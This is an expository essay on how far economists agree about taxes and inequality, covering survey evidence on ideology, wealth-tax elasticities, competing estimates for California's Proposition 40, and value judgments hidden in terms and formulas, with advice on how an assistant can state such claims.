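Fuchs and colleagues calculated that differences in how respondents defined labor supply would explain less than a fifth of the variance in their estimates. Respondents may have been thinking of hours per week, weeks per year or whether people have a job at all. The calculation assumed differences of the size found among four published elasticities for men, which ranged from about 0.10 to 0.36 depending on the definition.

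Labor economists did much better on how much unions raise their members' wages. Half of them put the figure between 10% and 15%, and only 12% of their intervals missed the average. The researchers credit the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who spent many years working out why studies of the question had reached different results. On most other questions, an assistant that repeats one expert's range will probably make a number sound more certain than it is, so the spread of estimates across experts is a better guide.

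### Broad agreement on the expert panel

Gordon and Dahl (2013) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Views among Economists*. They analyzed 80 questions that the Clark Center's US panel had answered by October 2012, when it had 41 members. Only 6% of the answers contradicted the consensus, and on 32 questions nobody contradicted it.

This measure is generous because it does not count "uncertain" answers, about a quarter of the total, as dissent. Counting every answer that differs from the most common one raises the share of dissent from 6% to 30%.

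Agreement was strongest where economists had done the most research. On questions with a large academic literature, economists were 25 percentage points less likely to answer "uncertain" and 8 points less likely to dissent than on questions with none. Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves. The most divisive question, whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly boost US exports, had little research behind it and no obvious connection to party politics.

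They also tested whether the panel split into camps. For questions where views about distribution or market failure might matter, they marked the answer that an economist with a "Chicago price theory" perspective, broadly one who trusts markets, would give. If there were camps, some panelists would consistently choose that answer and others would consistently reject it. The differences between panelists were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.70). Panelists from the same department or PhD program were no more likely to agree with each other.

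Both studies can be right. Fuchs and colleagues asked whether the government should adopt certain policies, while many of the panel's questions were about what a policy would do. The Fuchs survey's respondents also came from 40 universities, and the panel's from seven at that time.

How much economists appear to disagree also depends on whether they are asked for the direction of an effect or its size. In the earlier example, a flat tax on $100 billion of income rises from 50% to 55%. An economist who believes the elasticity is 0.1 expects about $4.5 billion more revenue, and one who believes it is 0.6 expects about $1.7 billion more. If a pollster asks whether the tax rise would increase revenue, both will say yes. If Fuchs and colleagues ask for the elasticity, the two economists will give very different answers. An assistant can use a panel vote as evidence of the direction of an effect,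 but it needs other evidence for the size.

### Agreement and ideology together

Economists can agree on most questions and still divide along political lines on the rest. Suppose 40 economists answer ten questions and four dissent on each, so agreement is always 90%. The disagreement looks random if the dissenters are different people each time, but ideology is a more likely explanation if the same four always dissent in favor of less government.

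Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, looked for such patterns in the Clark Center panel's answers to nearly 200 questions. On an important subset of these questions, panelists lined up along a scale from support for free markets to support for government intervention. Their positions were related to their party ties and their departments. Panelists were spread across most of the scale, including the middle, which helps explain why Gordon and Dahl found no separate camps.

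Van Gunten and colleagues also warn that the level of consensus depends on which questions the pollsters choose. The panel had voted on many textbook points, such as the benefits of free trade, and more controversial questions would have produced less agreement. Gordon and Dahl limited their own conclusion to the types of questions asked so far. The panel is small and unrepresentative, but *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data* (Van Gunten, 2023) found a similar ideological pattern and, again, moderately high agreement in representative surveys of economists.

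### Changing the name on a statement

Surveys like these cannot show whether ideology affects how economists judge an argument. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested this with an experiment on 2,425 economists in 19 countries. Participants rated 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Everyone read the same statements, but the researchers randomly varied the name attached to each one. Some participants saw a mainstream source and others a less mainstream one. For example, one passage was attributed to either Friedrich Hayek or Sigmund Freud. Another group saw no names.

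Average agreement was about 3.6 when a claim carried a mainstream name. A less mainstream name lowered it by 0.26 points, or 22% of a standard deviation, and removing the name lowered it by 0.41 points. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should judge a claim only on its content. *Who Said or What Said?* (2019), the working-paper version, also reports that experts in the relevant field reacted much as non-experts did.

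A reader who cannot check a claim may reasonably trust it more when it comes from someone with a good record. Javdani and Chang argue that this cannot explain their result, because a source's credibility should not depend on the reader's politics. In their data, attributing a statement to a less mainstream name reduced agreement by 5% of a standard deviation among economists on the far left and by 36% among those on the far right.

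That is good evidence that politics affected the ratings, but it has limits. The less mainstream sources were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones, so the experiment cannot show whether left-leaning economists would react the same way to names from the right. Economists with different politics may also have read different work and formed honest but different opinions of the same authors. The group that saw no names got a note saying that the researchers had left the names out so that participants would judge the content, and the note may have made people more critical. The researchers' rough estimate of the participation rate was only 15%.

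Many of the statements were about topics such as fairness or the methods of economics, so the experiment is better evidence of how economists judge arguments than of whether their politics changes their estimate of a tax elasticity.

### Politics and published estimates

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, studied the estimates directly. They matched members of the American Economic Association to records of campaign contributions and signatures on political petitions. Both records were available for 238 economists and indicated the same political side for 237 of them. They then trained a machine learning model to predict the politics of the economists in these records from phrases in their academic articles, adjusting for topic, and applied it to economists whose politics they did not know.

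Finally, they compared economists' predicted politics with results that earlier reviews had collected on labor supply, the minimum wage, job training and other subjects. Economists the model classed as more liberal tended to publish estimates that favored more government intervention. The "optimal" top tax rate was 77% using the most left-wing author's estimate of how top incomes respond to taxes, and 60% using the most right-wing author's.

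Choosing an optimal rate also requires a value judgment about how much top earners' losses matter, but this comparison changes only the elasticity. The two extremes produce optimal rates 17 points apart, and most economists would fall between them. The gap is still large compared with actual proposals, such as Biden's plan to raise the top US rate by 2.6 points. An assistant that takes its elasticity from a single study may therefore give an answer with a political lean, even if the answer contains no value-laden words. Using reviews that cover many research teams reduces that risk.

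Jelveh and colleagues do not claim that politics caused the differences. Economists on the left may choose methods that produce low elasticities, but someone who keeps finding low elasticities may also move to the left. A third factor, such as where economists trained, may also affect both their politics and their methods.

The 1996 survey has the same problem. Among public economists, elasticity estimates predicted support for removing the payroll tax cap much less strongly once the equation included values. This happens when estimates and values are correlated, and the published figures imply that economists whose elasticity estimates were 0.1 higher scored about two points further right on values. Among labor economists, adding values barely changed the result. Across the whole survey, correlations between values and estimates were small, with medians of 0.18 and 0.15, but more of them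 were statistically significant than chance would explain. Fuchs and colleagues accepted that values could influence estimates or estimates could influence values.

### What would separate facts from values

A survey could ask economists whether they would support a wealth tax if it raised all the money its sponsors promise, and then whether they would support it if it raised half. Those who change their answer are disagreeing at least partly about a prediction, while the rest are relying on something other than revenue. Fuchs and colleagues suggested a related question about which new findings would change respondents' policy views.

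To find out whether values distort beliefs about facts, researchers could show economists a study of tax avoidance and randomly vary only the result. If left-leaning economists find fault with the method when avoidance is high, and right-leaning economists find fault with the same method when it is low, their politics is affecting how they judge evidence. The two groups would have to object to opposite results, because a high or surprising result might deserve extra scrutiny from everyone. Researchers could also give the same data to teams with different politics and compare their estimates, so that any disagreement couldn't be due only to the teams studying different taxes or periods.

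Forecasts offer another test because they can be compared with what later happens. If New York City adopts the surcharge on second homes that the Clark Center's panel voted on, the revenue will show which panelists were right. One tax would prove little, since a single forecast can be wrong by chance. But if economists on the left kept overestimating the revenue from taxes on the rich, and economists on the right kept underestimating it, their values would be a likely cause of the errors.

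## When an empirical claim about wealth and taxes counts as settled

"The richest 1% of Americans own more than the poorest half" and "A 5% billionaire tax would raise $100 billion for California" are both empirical claims, but only the first is settled, meaning firm enough to state without attribution. Philosophers of science have proposed ways to tell settled claims from unsettled ones, mostly by looking at how many experts agree and how they came to agree.

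### Four tests

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science, argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that later scientists will almost certainly not overturn a claim if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members regard the claim as fact.

Economists rarely agree that much. None of the nine survey propositions in the table above reached 95%, even counting those who agreed with a proviso. On the Clark Center's 41-member US panel, three dissenters would keep a claim below 95%. But Vickers wanted to identify claims that will last indefinitely, and an assistant doesn't need that much assurance to state a claim. Pollsters also seldom ask economists about what everyone in the field takes for granted. Very high agreement is therefore good evidence that a claim is settled, but lower agreement or the lack of a poll doesn't show that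 it's unsettled.

Researchers may also agree because they share a bias or a common enemy, as Boaz Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). He argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gives three conditions. The researchers must mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same standards of evidence. Different kinds of evidence must appear to support the claim. The researchers must also be socially diverse, so that a shared background or interest is unlikely to explain their agreement.

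Between them, Vickers and Miller suggest four things to check: what share of experts agree, whether they reached their views independently, whether different methods give similar results, and whether those results have held up over time. Independence is easy to overlook. If ten economists take their figures from the same faulty list, their agreement is little stronger evidence than one economist's opinion.

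### The minimum wage

The minimum wage is a useful case for trying out these tests because economists changed their minds about it. In the 1976 survey of American economists, 90% agreed, with or without a proviso, that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. The figure was 79% in 1990, about 74% in 2000 and 65% in 2020.

New evidence was one reason. David Card and Alan Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992. The standard theory predicted that New Jersey's restaurants would cut jobs relative to Pennsylvania's, but Card and Krueger found no relative drop in employment. David Neumark and William Wascher then collected payroll records from restaurants in the same area and did find one. Card and Krueger replied with government payroll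 data that showed little effect either way.

The dispute has continued with better data. Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer (2019) studied 138 increases in state minimum wages. The number of jobs paying less than the new minimum fell, but the number paying at or just above it rose by about as much. Neumark and Peter Shirley (2022) reviewed American studies and found that nearly 80% of the studies' preferred estimates were negative, meaning higher minimums went with fewer jobs. Both results could be right if the usual effect is a small loss of jobs that is hard to tell from zero.

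The 1976 consensus would have narrowly failed Vickers's test. It did worse on variety of evidence, because most economists relied on the same textbook model of a competitive labor market, and most of the statistical studies compared national teenage employment in years with higher and lower minimum wages. Few researchers had compared neighboring places, as Card and Krueger later did.

The proposition was also worded too loosely to settle. Almost no economists doubt that a minimum wage of $100 an hour would destroy jobs, but many think a modest increase destroys few or none. An assistant should therefore ask what size of increase the user means, or say what size the evidence covers.

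### The concentration of wealth

The Federal Reserve publishes quarterly estimates of who owns American household wealth. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimated that the richest 0.1% owned about 14%, the richest 1% about 32%, the richest 10% about 68%, and the bottom half about 2.5%. The top 1% therefore owned more than ten times as much as the bottom half.

These estimates come mainly from a household survey that deliberately includes many rich families. The Fed's economists scale the answers to match national totals and add the fortunes on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, whom the survey leaves out.

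Other researchers work backwards from tax returns. If bonds pay 2% a year, someone who reports $20,000 of interest presumably owns $1 million of bonds. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016) used this method to estimate that the richest 0.1% held 22% of US wealth in 2012. But if rich people's bonds pay 5%, the same $20,000 implies only $400,000. Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2023) allowed for such differences and estimated about 15%, close to the Fed's figure. Saez and Zucman, writing with Boll in *California Billionaires* (2026), describe this later method as more sophisticated, so part of the gap has closed.

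The claim that American wealth is highly concentrated easily counts as settled, because a survey, tax returns and a magazine's list of fortunes all support it. How much concentration has grown depends more on what counts as wealth. Boll and colleagues calculate that the fortunes of the richest 0.0002% of families, about 400 today, rose from about 2% of US annual output in the early 1980s to 23.5% in 2026. Yet Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin found that the shares of broader top groups changed little over three decades once they counted future Social Security benefits as wealth. An assistant can say that American wealth is highly concentrated without defining wealth, but should define it when saying how much concentration has grown.

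### The rise in top income shares

Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2018) estimated that the top 1% received about 12% of US pretax income in 1980 and 20% in 2014. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, two government economists, estimated in 2024 that the share rose from roughly 10% around 1980 to about 14% in 2019. The estimates differ more for income after taxes and government benefits. Piketty and colleagues put the top 1%'s share at nearly 16% in 2014, while Auten and Splinter put it at about 9% in 2019, hardly higher than in the early 1960s.

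Both teams try to allocate all national income, about 40% of which does not appear on individual tax returns. Most of the gap between their results comes from how they allocate that missing part.

Unreported business income makes a large difference. Piketty and colleagues assigned it roughly in proportion to reported business income, so if the top 1% report half of a type of profit, they are also assigned half of the unreported profit. Auten and Splinter instead used the results of random tax audits and assigned much more of it to people with lower incomes. Saez and Zucman object that auditors catch a plumber's undeclared cash more easily than money that passes through layers of partnerships or foreign accounts. The objection is reasonable, and research with tax authority data has found that random audits miss a good deal of evasion at the top, but this doesn't establish that a proportional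 split is right.

Retirement income raises a similar problem, because investments in pension accounts grow for years before anyone pays tax on them. Piketty and colleagues estimated who owns that growth partly from people's wages and pension payments. Auten and Splinter argue that this assigned too much of it to people at the top of the income distribution, in part because some recorded payments were only transfers between accounts. Piketty and colleagues also count companies' retained profits as shareholders' income, which Cal State Fullerton, in a report on wealth taxes, identifies as the most contested choice.

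Much of the remaining gap in the after-tax figures comes from how each team allocates government benefits. Neither team can observe who benefits from spending such as defense, so Piketty and colleagues divided it in proportion to income after taxes and benefits, while Auten and Splinter divided half of it equally among everyone. Equal division gives the bottom half far more than proportional division does. Choices like this can carry value judgments, which the next section discusses.

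Two research teams disagree about nearly every adjustment to the data, but both find that the top 1%'s share of pretax income has risen since 1980. The Congressional Budget Office, which uses a third definition of income, also finds a rise. The increase is about 4 percentage points in one team's series and 8 in the other's, so an assistant can treat the rise as settled, but not the claim that it was large. For income after taxes and benefits, an assistant should report both series and explain why they differ.

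### How owners respond to a wealth tax

Economists often measure this response with a semi-elasticity, the percentage fall in taxable wealth when the annual tax rises by one percentage point. Their estimates range from almost nothing to more than 40%.

The largest estimates of how reported wealth responds to wealth taxes come from Switzerland, where regions called cantons set their own rates. Marius Brülhart and colleagues (2022) found that cutting the tax by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. They attributed about a quarter of that rise to people moving and a fifth to higher house prices. Extra saving could explain little of the rest, so they suspected that much of it came from reduced evasion. Swiss banks do not report customers' financial wealth to the tax authorities, which makes it easy to hide.

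The Scandinavian estimates are much smaller. David Seim's (2017) results for Sweden's former wealth tax imply that an extra percentage point of tax lowered reported wealth by 0.1% to 0.3%. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues (2024) studied migration from Sweden and Denmark and estimated that an extra percentage point lowered the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run.

These researchers measured different things. Seim looked at people near the threshold where the tax began, which mainly captures quick changes in what they reported. Swedish banks and employers sent much of that information directly to the government, so people could hide less. Brülhart and colleagues measured all responses over six years, in a small country where someone can move to a canton with lower taxes and keep the same job. An earlier study of Denmark, by Jakobsen, Jakobsen, Kleven and Zucman (2020), found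 larger effects among the very wealthy and over longer periods, so not all of the Scandinavian evidence is reassuring for supporters of a wealth tax.

Estimates of moves within a country vary less. The Swiss result implies that an extra percentage point of tax drives away about 10% of taxable wealth. Boll and colleagues report 8% to 10% for Spain, where rich people could avoid regional wealth taxes by registering in Madrid. Both figures are for millionaires, and billionaires may behave differently.

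Because the estimates vary so widely, their average can mislead. One revenue estimate for Senator Warren's federal wealth tax used four studies, in which a 1% tax lowered reported wealth by 0.5%, 0.5%, 2.5% and 28.5%. The average is 8%, but without the last figure, from an earlier version of the Swiss research, it would be about 1.2%. The Tax Foundation applied the 8% figure to Senator Sanders's proposed 5% federal tax and calculated that about a third of the tax base would disappear. Saez and Zucman assumed that 10% would, reasoning that the government could carefully audit the thousand or so people who would owe the tax and that few would escape by moving. The Tax Foundation's assumption lowers expected revenue over ten years from $4.4 trillion to about $3.3 trillion.

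The size of the response also determines how high a government can raise the rate before revenue starts to fall. In a simple model, that point is an annual rate of 1/*e*, where *e* is the semi-elasticity. With *e* = 10, the figure Boll and colleagues use for moves, revenue peaks at 10%. When they also allow for the tax shrinking fortunes year after year, the peak falls to 3.8%. With the full Swiss response of 43, the simple formula gives about 2.3%. All the studies find that owners respond, but that is very little help to a government choosing a rate.

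### What California's billionaire tax would have raised

Proposition 40 would have taxed people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, on their wealth at the end of that year. It excluded most pensions and any real estate they owned directly. The $100 billion estimate came from *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*, by Galle, Gamage and colleagues. They started with $2.19 trillion of billionaire wealth, took 5%, and subtracted 10% of the result to account for all avoidance. Saez, one of the report's authors, also gave unpaid advice on the design of the measure. He and his co-authors on *California Billionaires* later applied the same method to wealth of about $2.3 trillion and got $104 billion.

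Economists at Stanford's Hoover Institution reached much lower figures. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, a summary of their first analysis, starts with the same $2.19 trillion. Excluding directly owned homes and people who had already left California lowered the estimated revenue from $109.5 billion to $94.2 billion before any avoidance. Excluding six billionaires who publicly announced departures before January 1 lowered it to $67.5 billion. The economists then used European evidence to allow for people who left quietly, which brought the estimate to about $40 billion. Lin (2026), in *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall*, reports that two of the economists, Benjamin Jaros and Joshua Rauh, cut it to about $30 billion in October 2026, partly to allow for the risk that courts would strike the tax down.

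| Estimate | Assumption about departures and avoidance | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Galle and colleagues | 10% lost to all avoidance | About $100 billion |
| Boll and colleagues, main estimate | 10% lost to all avoidance | $104 billion |
| Boll and colleagues, more departures | Larry Page and three others also left in time | $89 billion |
| Boll and colleagues, more billionaires | Adds 368 people *Forbes* probably missed, with more evasion | $128 billion |
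| Hoover, first version | Announced departures succeed, and others leave quietly | About $40 billion |
| Jaros and Rauh, October | Nearly 30% of the tax base gone, plus a discount for legal risk | $28–36 billion |

One disagreement came from an error in *Forbes*, which listed Oracle's Larry Ellison as a Californian until January 2026, although he had left for Hawaii in 2020. The mistake added about $12 billion to the early revenue estimate. Both teams now leave him out, but the case shows how easily one source's error can spread through several studies. Hoces de la Guardia (2026) recalculated the tables in the *California Billionaires* paper from the original data. This kind of check can catch arithmetic errors, but it can't establish who had moved.

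Much of the remaining gap depends on whether Page and Sergey Brin left California in time to avoid the tax. Fortune (2026) put Page's tax at $13 billion and Brin's at about $12 billion. The Hoover economists count both as gone. Boll and colleagues think Page might have left in time but Brin probably did not, because he still worked at Alphabet in Silicon Valley and reportedly spent half his time in the state. A court would have had to decide under California's strict residency rules, and elasticity estimates can't predict how it would rule on one person.

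Even if everyone had agreed about departures, the revenue estimate would have kept changing with share prices. California billionaires' wealth ranged from $1.93 trillion to $2.35 trillion in the first half of 2026. Assuming 10% avoidance, the tax would raise $87 billion at the bottom of that range and $106 billion at the top.

The dispute over lost income tax is deeper. Jaros and Rauh put the loss at $1 billion to $3.5 billion a year, while Boll and colleagues put it at $0.15 billion to $0.56 billion. Boll and colleagues argue that the largest fortunes produce very little taxable income, and company filings support this. Page and Brin sold no Alphabet stock and received no dividends in 2019, 2020 or 2023, so they owed no California income tax on their Alphabet wealth in those years.

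How long the losses would last matters even more. At a discount rate of 1.5%, which Boll and colleagues attribute to the Hoover analysis, losing $1 billion a year is equivalent to losing $67 billion today if the losses are permanent, but less than $5 billion if they last five years. If the tax raised $30 billion, California would be $37 billion worse off with permanent losses and about $25 billion better off with five years of losses. Jaros and Rauh assumed permanent losses and estimated a net cost of $38.9 billion.

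Boll and colleagues call it inconsistent to assume both a one-time tax and permanent departures, because if no further tax followed, some people would return and new fortunes would replace old ones. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?*, Jaros answered that departures depend on whether billionaires believe the state will tax them again. California's history gives them some reason to believe it will. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* guide notes that voters approved a "temporary" income tax increase in 2012 and extended it in 2016. ABC News reported that they extended it indefinitely in November 2026.

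But if billionaires leave because they correctly expect more wealth taxes, a fair calculation should also include the revenue from those taxes. The Hoover result holds only if they stay away forever out of fear of a tax that never comes. That seems unlikely for most, although a few years of losses are plausible.

The state's analysts were more cautious in the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. They expected the tax to raise "tens of billions of dollars" and noted a possible income tax loss of less than $1 billion a year, but called the amount and timing of the wealth tax revenue "very hard to predict". In an earlier letter, the Legislative Analyst's Office had called an ongoing loss "likely" and put it at hundreds of millions of dollars "or more" a year.

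Voters rejected the measure by 52% to 48%. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (2026). The vote doesn't show which revenue estimate was right, and the state will never collect the tax, so nobody can compare the estimates with actual receipts. Economists can still watch whether the people who left come back. Voters also banned future state taxes on financial assets, so most of the threat has gone for now. If those people stay away anyway, the assumption of lasting losses will look more plausible. That evidence won't be conclusive, though, because the union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028.

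### Stating direction and size

An assistant can often be firm about the direction of an effect while giving a range for its size, or no figure at all.

| Claim | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| US wealth is highly concentrated | Assert | Assert the Federal Reserve's shares as estimates, with their date |
| Top income shares have risen | Assert for pretax income since 1980; report both sides for income after taxes and benefits | Report a rise of about 4 to 8 percentage points before tax |
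| Owners respond to wealth taxes | Assert | Report estimates with the country, the period and the kind of response |
| California's tax would have raised money | Assert for the initial revenue, if courts upheld the tax; leave open for the long-run net effect | Report roughly $30 billion to $130 billion, with the assumptions about departures |

An assistant could therefore give a short and fairly definite answer to someone who asks what Proposition 40 would have raised: "It would probably have raised tens of billions of dollars at first, if it had survived in court. Estimates ran from about $30 billion to more than $100 billion, mainly because economists disagreed about how many billionaires had already left. Whether the state would have come out ahead depends on how long those people stayed away."

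## Claims that combine facts and values

A user who has heard how much Proposition 40 might have raised may then ask whether it would have made billionaires pay their fair share. A revenue estimate can't answer that, because "fair share" includes a value judgment. Most people notice that judgment, but they are less likely to notice one in a technical term, a number an economist puts into a formula, or a decision about how much evidence is enough.

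### Words that carry a judgment

In 2007, the top 1% of American tax filers received 23.5% of all income and paid 40.4% of federal income tax, at an average rate of 22.4%. People who accept all three figures can still disagree about whether this group paid its fair share. Someone who thinks everybody should pay the same percentage of their income would conclude that it paid too much, while someone who thinks taxes should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone might conclude that it paid too little, because a person with $1 million can give up a fifth of it without going short of anything important.

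The word "loophole" carries a less obvious judgment, suggesting that a rule lets people escape tax they ought to pay, usually because lawmakers made a mistake. When an American dies owning shares, the heirs can generally treat the market value at death as the purchase price, so nobody pays income tax on the gain during the owner's lifetime. Critics call this a loophole. Defenders point out that heirs may not know what the shares cost decades ago, and that the largest estates owe estate tax. Congress has kept the rule for most of the past century, so it is hardly an oversight. An assistant can explain the rule and say who calls it a loophole.

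"Distortion" causes more trouble because economists use it as a technical term. A tax distorts a choice if it changes what people do by making one option less rewarding than another. For example, a surgeon might retire at 60 instead of 65 because the government takes half of each extra dollar. In ordinary English, distorting something means spoiling it, so a reader may think the economist means that 65 was the right age to retire. "The tax leads some surgeons to retire earlier" gives the same information without that suggestion.

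Economists often call a policy efficient if it produces the largest total gain, measuring everyone's gains and losses in dollars. Suppose a policy gives a billionaire $1,200 and costs ten low-paid workers $100 each. The total gain is $200, so by this measure the policy is better than doing nothing. But this measure treats a dollar as equally valuable to the billionaire and to a worker. If a dollar matters 50 times as much to a worker, the workers' $1,000 loss is as bad as a $50,000 loss would be for the billionaire, which far outweighs the $1,200 gain.

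Defenders of the dollar total reply that it measures only the size of the gain, and that the government can deal with its distribution separately. The billionaire could pay each worker $110 and still be $100 better off. That is a good reason to calculate the total, but the workers benefit only if the payment is made. Robbins's point that observation cannot compare two people's satisfaction doesn't justify the total either, since treating every dollar as equal also compares people.

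Even the inflation rate involves a choice of this kind. *In Defense of Alternative Facts* (Reiss, 2018) gives "The current inflation rate is 2%" as an example of an apparently factual claim that nobody can establish without value judgments. Suppose food prices rise by 10% and all other prices stay the same. One household spends $20,000 a year, half of it on food, so its costs rise by 5%. Another spends $180,000, a tenth of it on food, so its costs rise by 1%. Official price indexes usually weight goods by total spending, which here gives inflation of 1.4%. Counting the two households equally gives 3%.

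The official rate is still a factual matter once statisticians have chosen a method, because they can calculate it correctly or incorrectly. An assistant can therefore assert the result. The choice of method matters when a user wants to know whose living costs have risen.

Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, distinguishes evaluative statements from value judgments proper. A person can say that a tax is inefficient by the economists' measure without judging it a bad tax, just as a lawyer can say that an act is illegal without condemning it. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, uses "mixed claim" for empirical generalizations about things such as health and well-being, whose definitions rely on a standard of what is good. She argues that scientists should keep such claims and develop principles for using them. That seems right for assistants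 too. They could not explain much tax policy without the word "efficient", but they can say what it measures.

### A value inside a formula

Economists often disagree about how high the top income tax rate should be. One well-known formula, from the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, gives this answer:

top tax rate = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + ae)

The elasticity e and the number a are both empirical. The elasticity measures how strongly top earners' reported income responds to the share of each extra dollar they keep. The number a describes the shape of the top of the income distribution and equals the average income of people in the top bracket, divided by how far that average exceeds the income at which the bracket starts. If the bracket starts at $400,000 and the average is $1.2 million, roughly the US figures for the top 1% in 2007, a is 1.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1.5.

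The remaining number, g, is a welfare weight. It is the value placed on one more dollar for a top earner, relative to one more dollar of public funds. If g is 0.5, taking $1 from a top earner is worthwhile as long as the public gains more than 50 cents. If g is 0, the top earner's loss doesn't count. Researchers can't determine the right value of g from tax returns or experiments.

The formula comes from weighing the revenue gained from a small tax rise against the revenue lost. Suppose the top rate goes from 50% to 51%. If nobody changes their behavior, the average top earner pays an extra 1% of the $800,000 above the threshold, or $8,000. But top earners now keep 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, a fall of 2%. If e is 0.25, their reported income falls by 0.5%, or $6,000, and the government loses about $3,000 of tax on it, leaving a net gain of about $5,000.

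If g is 0, the government should keep raising the rate until doing so brings in no more revenue, at about 73%. If g is 0.5, it must also count half of the $8,000 that each top earner loses. Raising the rate from 50% to 51% is then worth only $1,000, which is the $5,000 in extra revenue minus $4,000, and the best rate is about 57%. The table shows the results for other values, with a fixed at 1.5.

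| Welfare weight on top earners (g) | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 40% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising g from 0 to 0.5 lowers the rate from 73% to 57%. Leaving g at 0 and raising e from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it by exactly the same amount, because the rate depends on e and g only through e ÷ (1 − g), so doubling e has the same effect as halving 1 − g. An economist who says only that the top rate should be 57% could believe that top earners respond strongly to taxes, or that their losses matter a good deal.

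The same ambiguity affects arguments about existing taxes. In 2011, the top US rate was about 42.5%, counting federal and state income taxes, Medicare tax and sales taxes. The formula gives that rate if e is 0.9 and g is 0, or if e is 0.25 and g is 0.72. Dasgupta (2005) argues in *What Do Economists Analyze and Why* that economists debating social policy speak or write as though they agree on values and differ only about the facts. If so, two economists who use different values of g may argue only about e. An assistant can help by asking what rate each would support if they agreed on e.

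Some economists set g close to 0 because they think an extra dollar means very little to someone so rich. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to a person's consumption, it was worth about 4% as much to the average member of the top 1% in 2007 as to the median family. Setting g at 0.04 instead of 0 lowers the top rate by about one percentage point. But this argument assumes that the government should maximize total satisfaction, which is a value judgment.

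A person who judges taxes purely by the total gain in dollars is also choosing a welfare weight, because counting every dollar equally sets g at 1. The formula would then give a top rate of zero, and the government would have to raise money without reducing what top earners keep from an extra dollar.

The elasticity is a fact about a particular tax system, and governments can change it. One study of high earners put the elasticity at 0.57 for taxable income but only 0.17 for income before deductions. With g at 0, those figures give top rates of 54% and 80%. High earners can use deductions to reduce their taxable income without working less, so a government that removed deductions could raise the revenue-maximizing rate.

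A change in wording can therefore turn an empirical claim into a mixed one. An assistant can examine the evidence for the empirical claim "About 73% is the revenue-maximizing top rate if the elasticity is 0.25." "The optimal top rate is 73%" is a mixed claim, because accepting it also means accepting that top earners' losses should be given no weight. An assistant should also mention that 73% covers all taxes combined, since many users would assume it meant federal income tax.

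### How much evidence is enough

Values may also affect which empirical claims people accept. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk means the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives a short version.

Rudner began with the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. He added that no amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. His crucial premise was that the strength of evidence needed depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. A scientist should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science,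 not only when they choose topics or apply results.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main examples were studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. In a given experiment, researchers who demand a larger difference between exposed and unexposed animals will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. False alarms lead to needless regulation, while missed dangers damage people's health, so the right balance depends partly on how much each outcome matters.

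Douglas found similar risks before researchers reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and classify data. For example, in the dispute over top income shares, each team had to decide how to allocate unreported income before it could calculate a share. But Douglas gave values only an indirect role at these stages. They can help determine how much evidence a researcher should demand, but a researcher's hope that a tax will succeed doesn't count as evidence that it will.

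In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a test of whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor might use the vaccine on children and a vet might use it on pet monkeys. The doctor needs to be surer that it is safe, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis suits them both. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report how probable the hypothesis is and let the doctor and the vet weigh their own risks.

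It makes sense to act on a claim if its probability is greater than L ÷ (L + G), where L is the loss from acting on it if it is false and G is the gain if it is true. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a tax will raise at least $30 billion. A voter who thinks L and G are equal needs only a probability above 50% to support the tax. An official who would have to close newly built clinics if the money didn't arrive might think L is nine times as large as G, and so need a probability above 90%. An assistant should give the 80% figure so that both can decide for themselves, because simply saying the tax will raise $30 billion would mislead the official.

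Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, without attaching a probability to them. He wrote that these difficulties might defeat his own account but could not save Rudner's.

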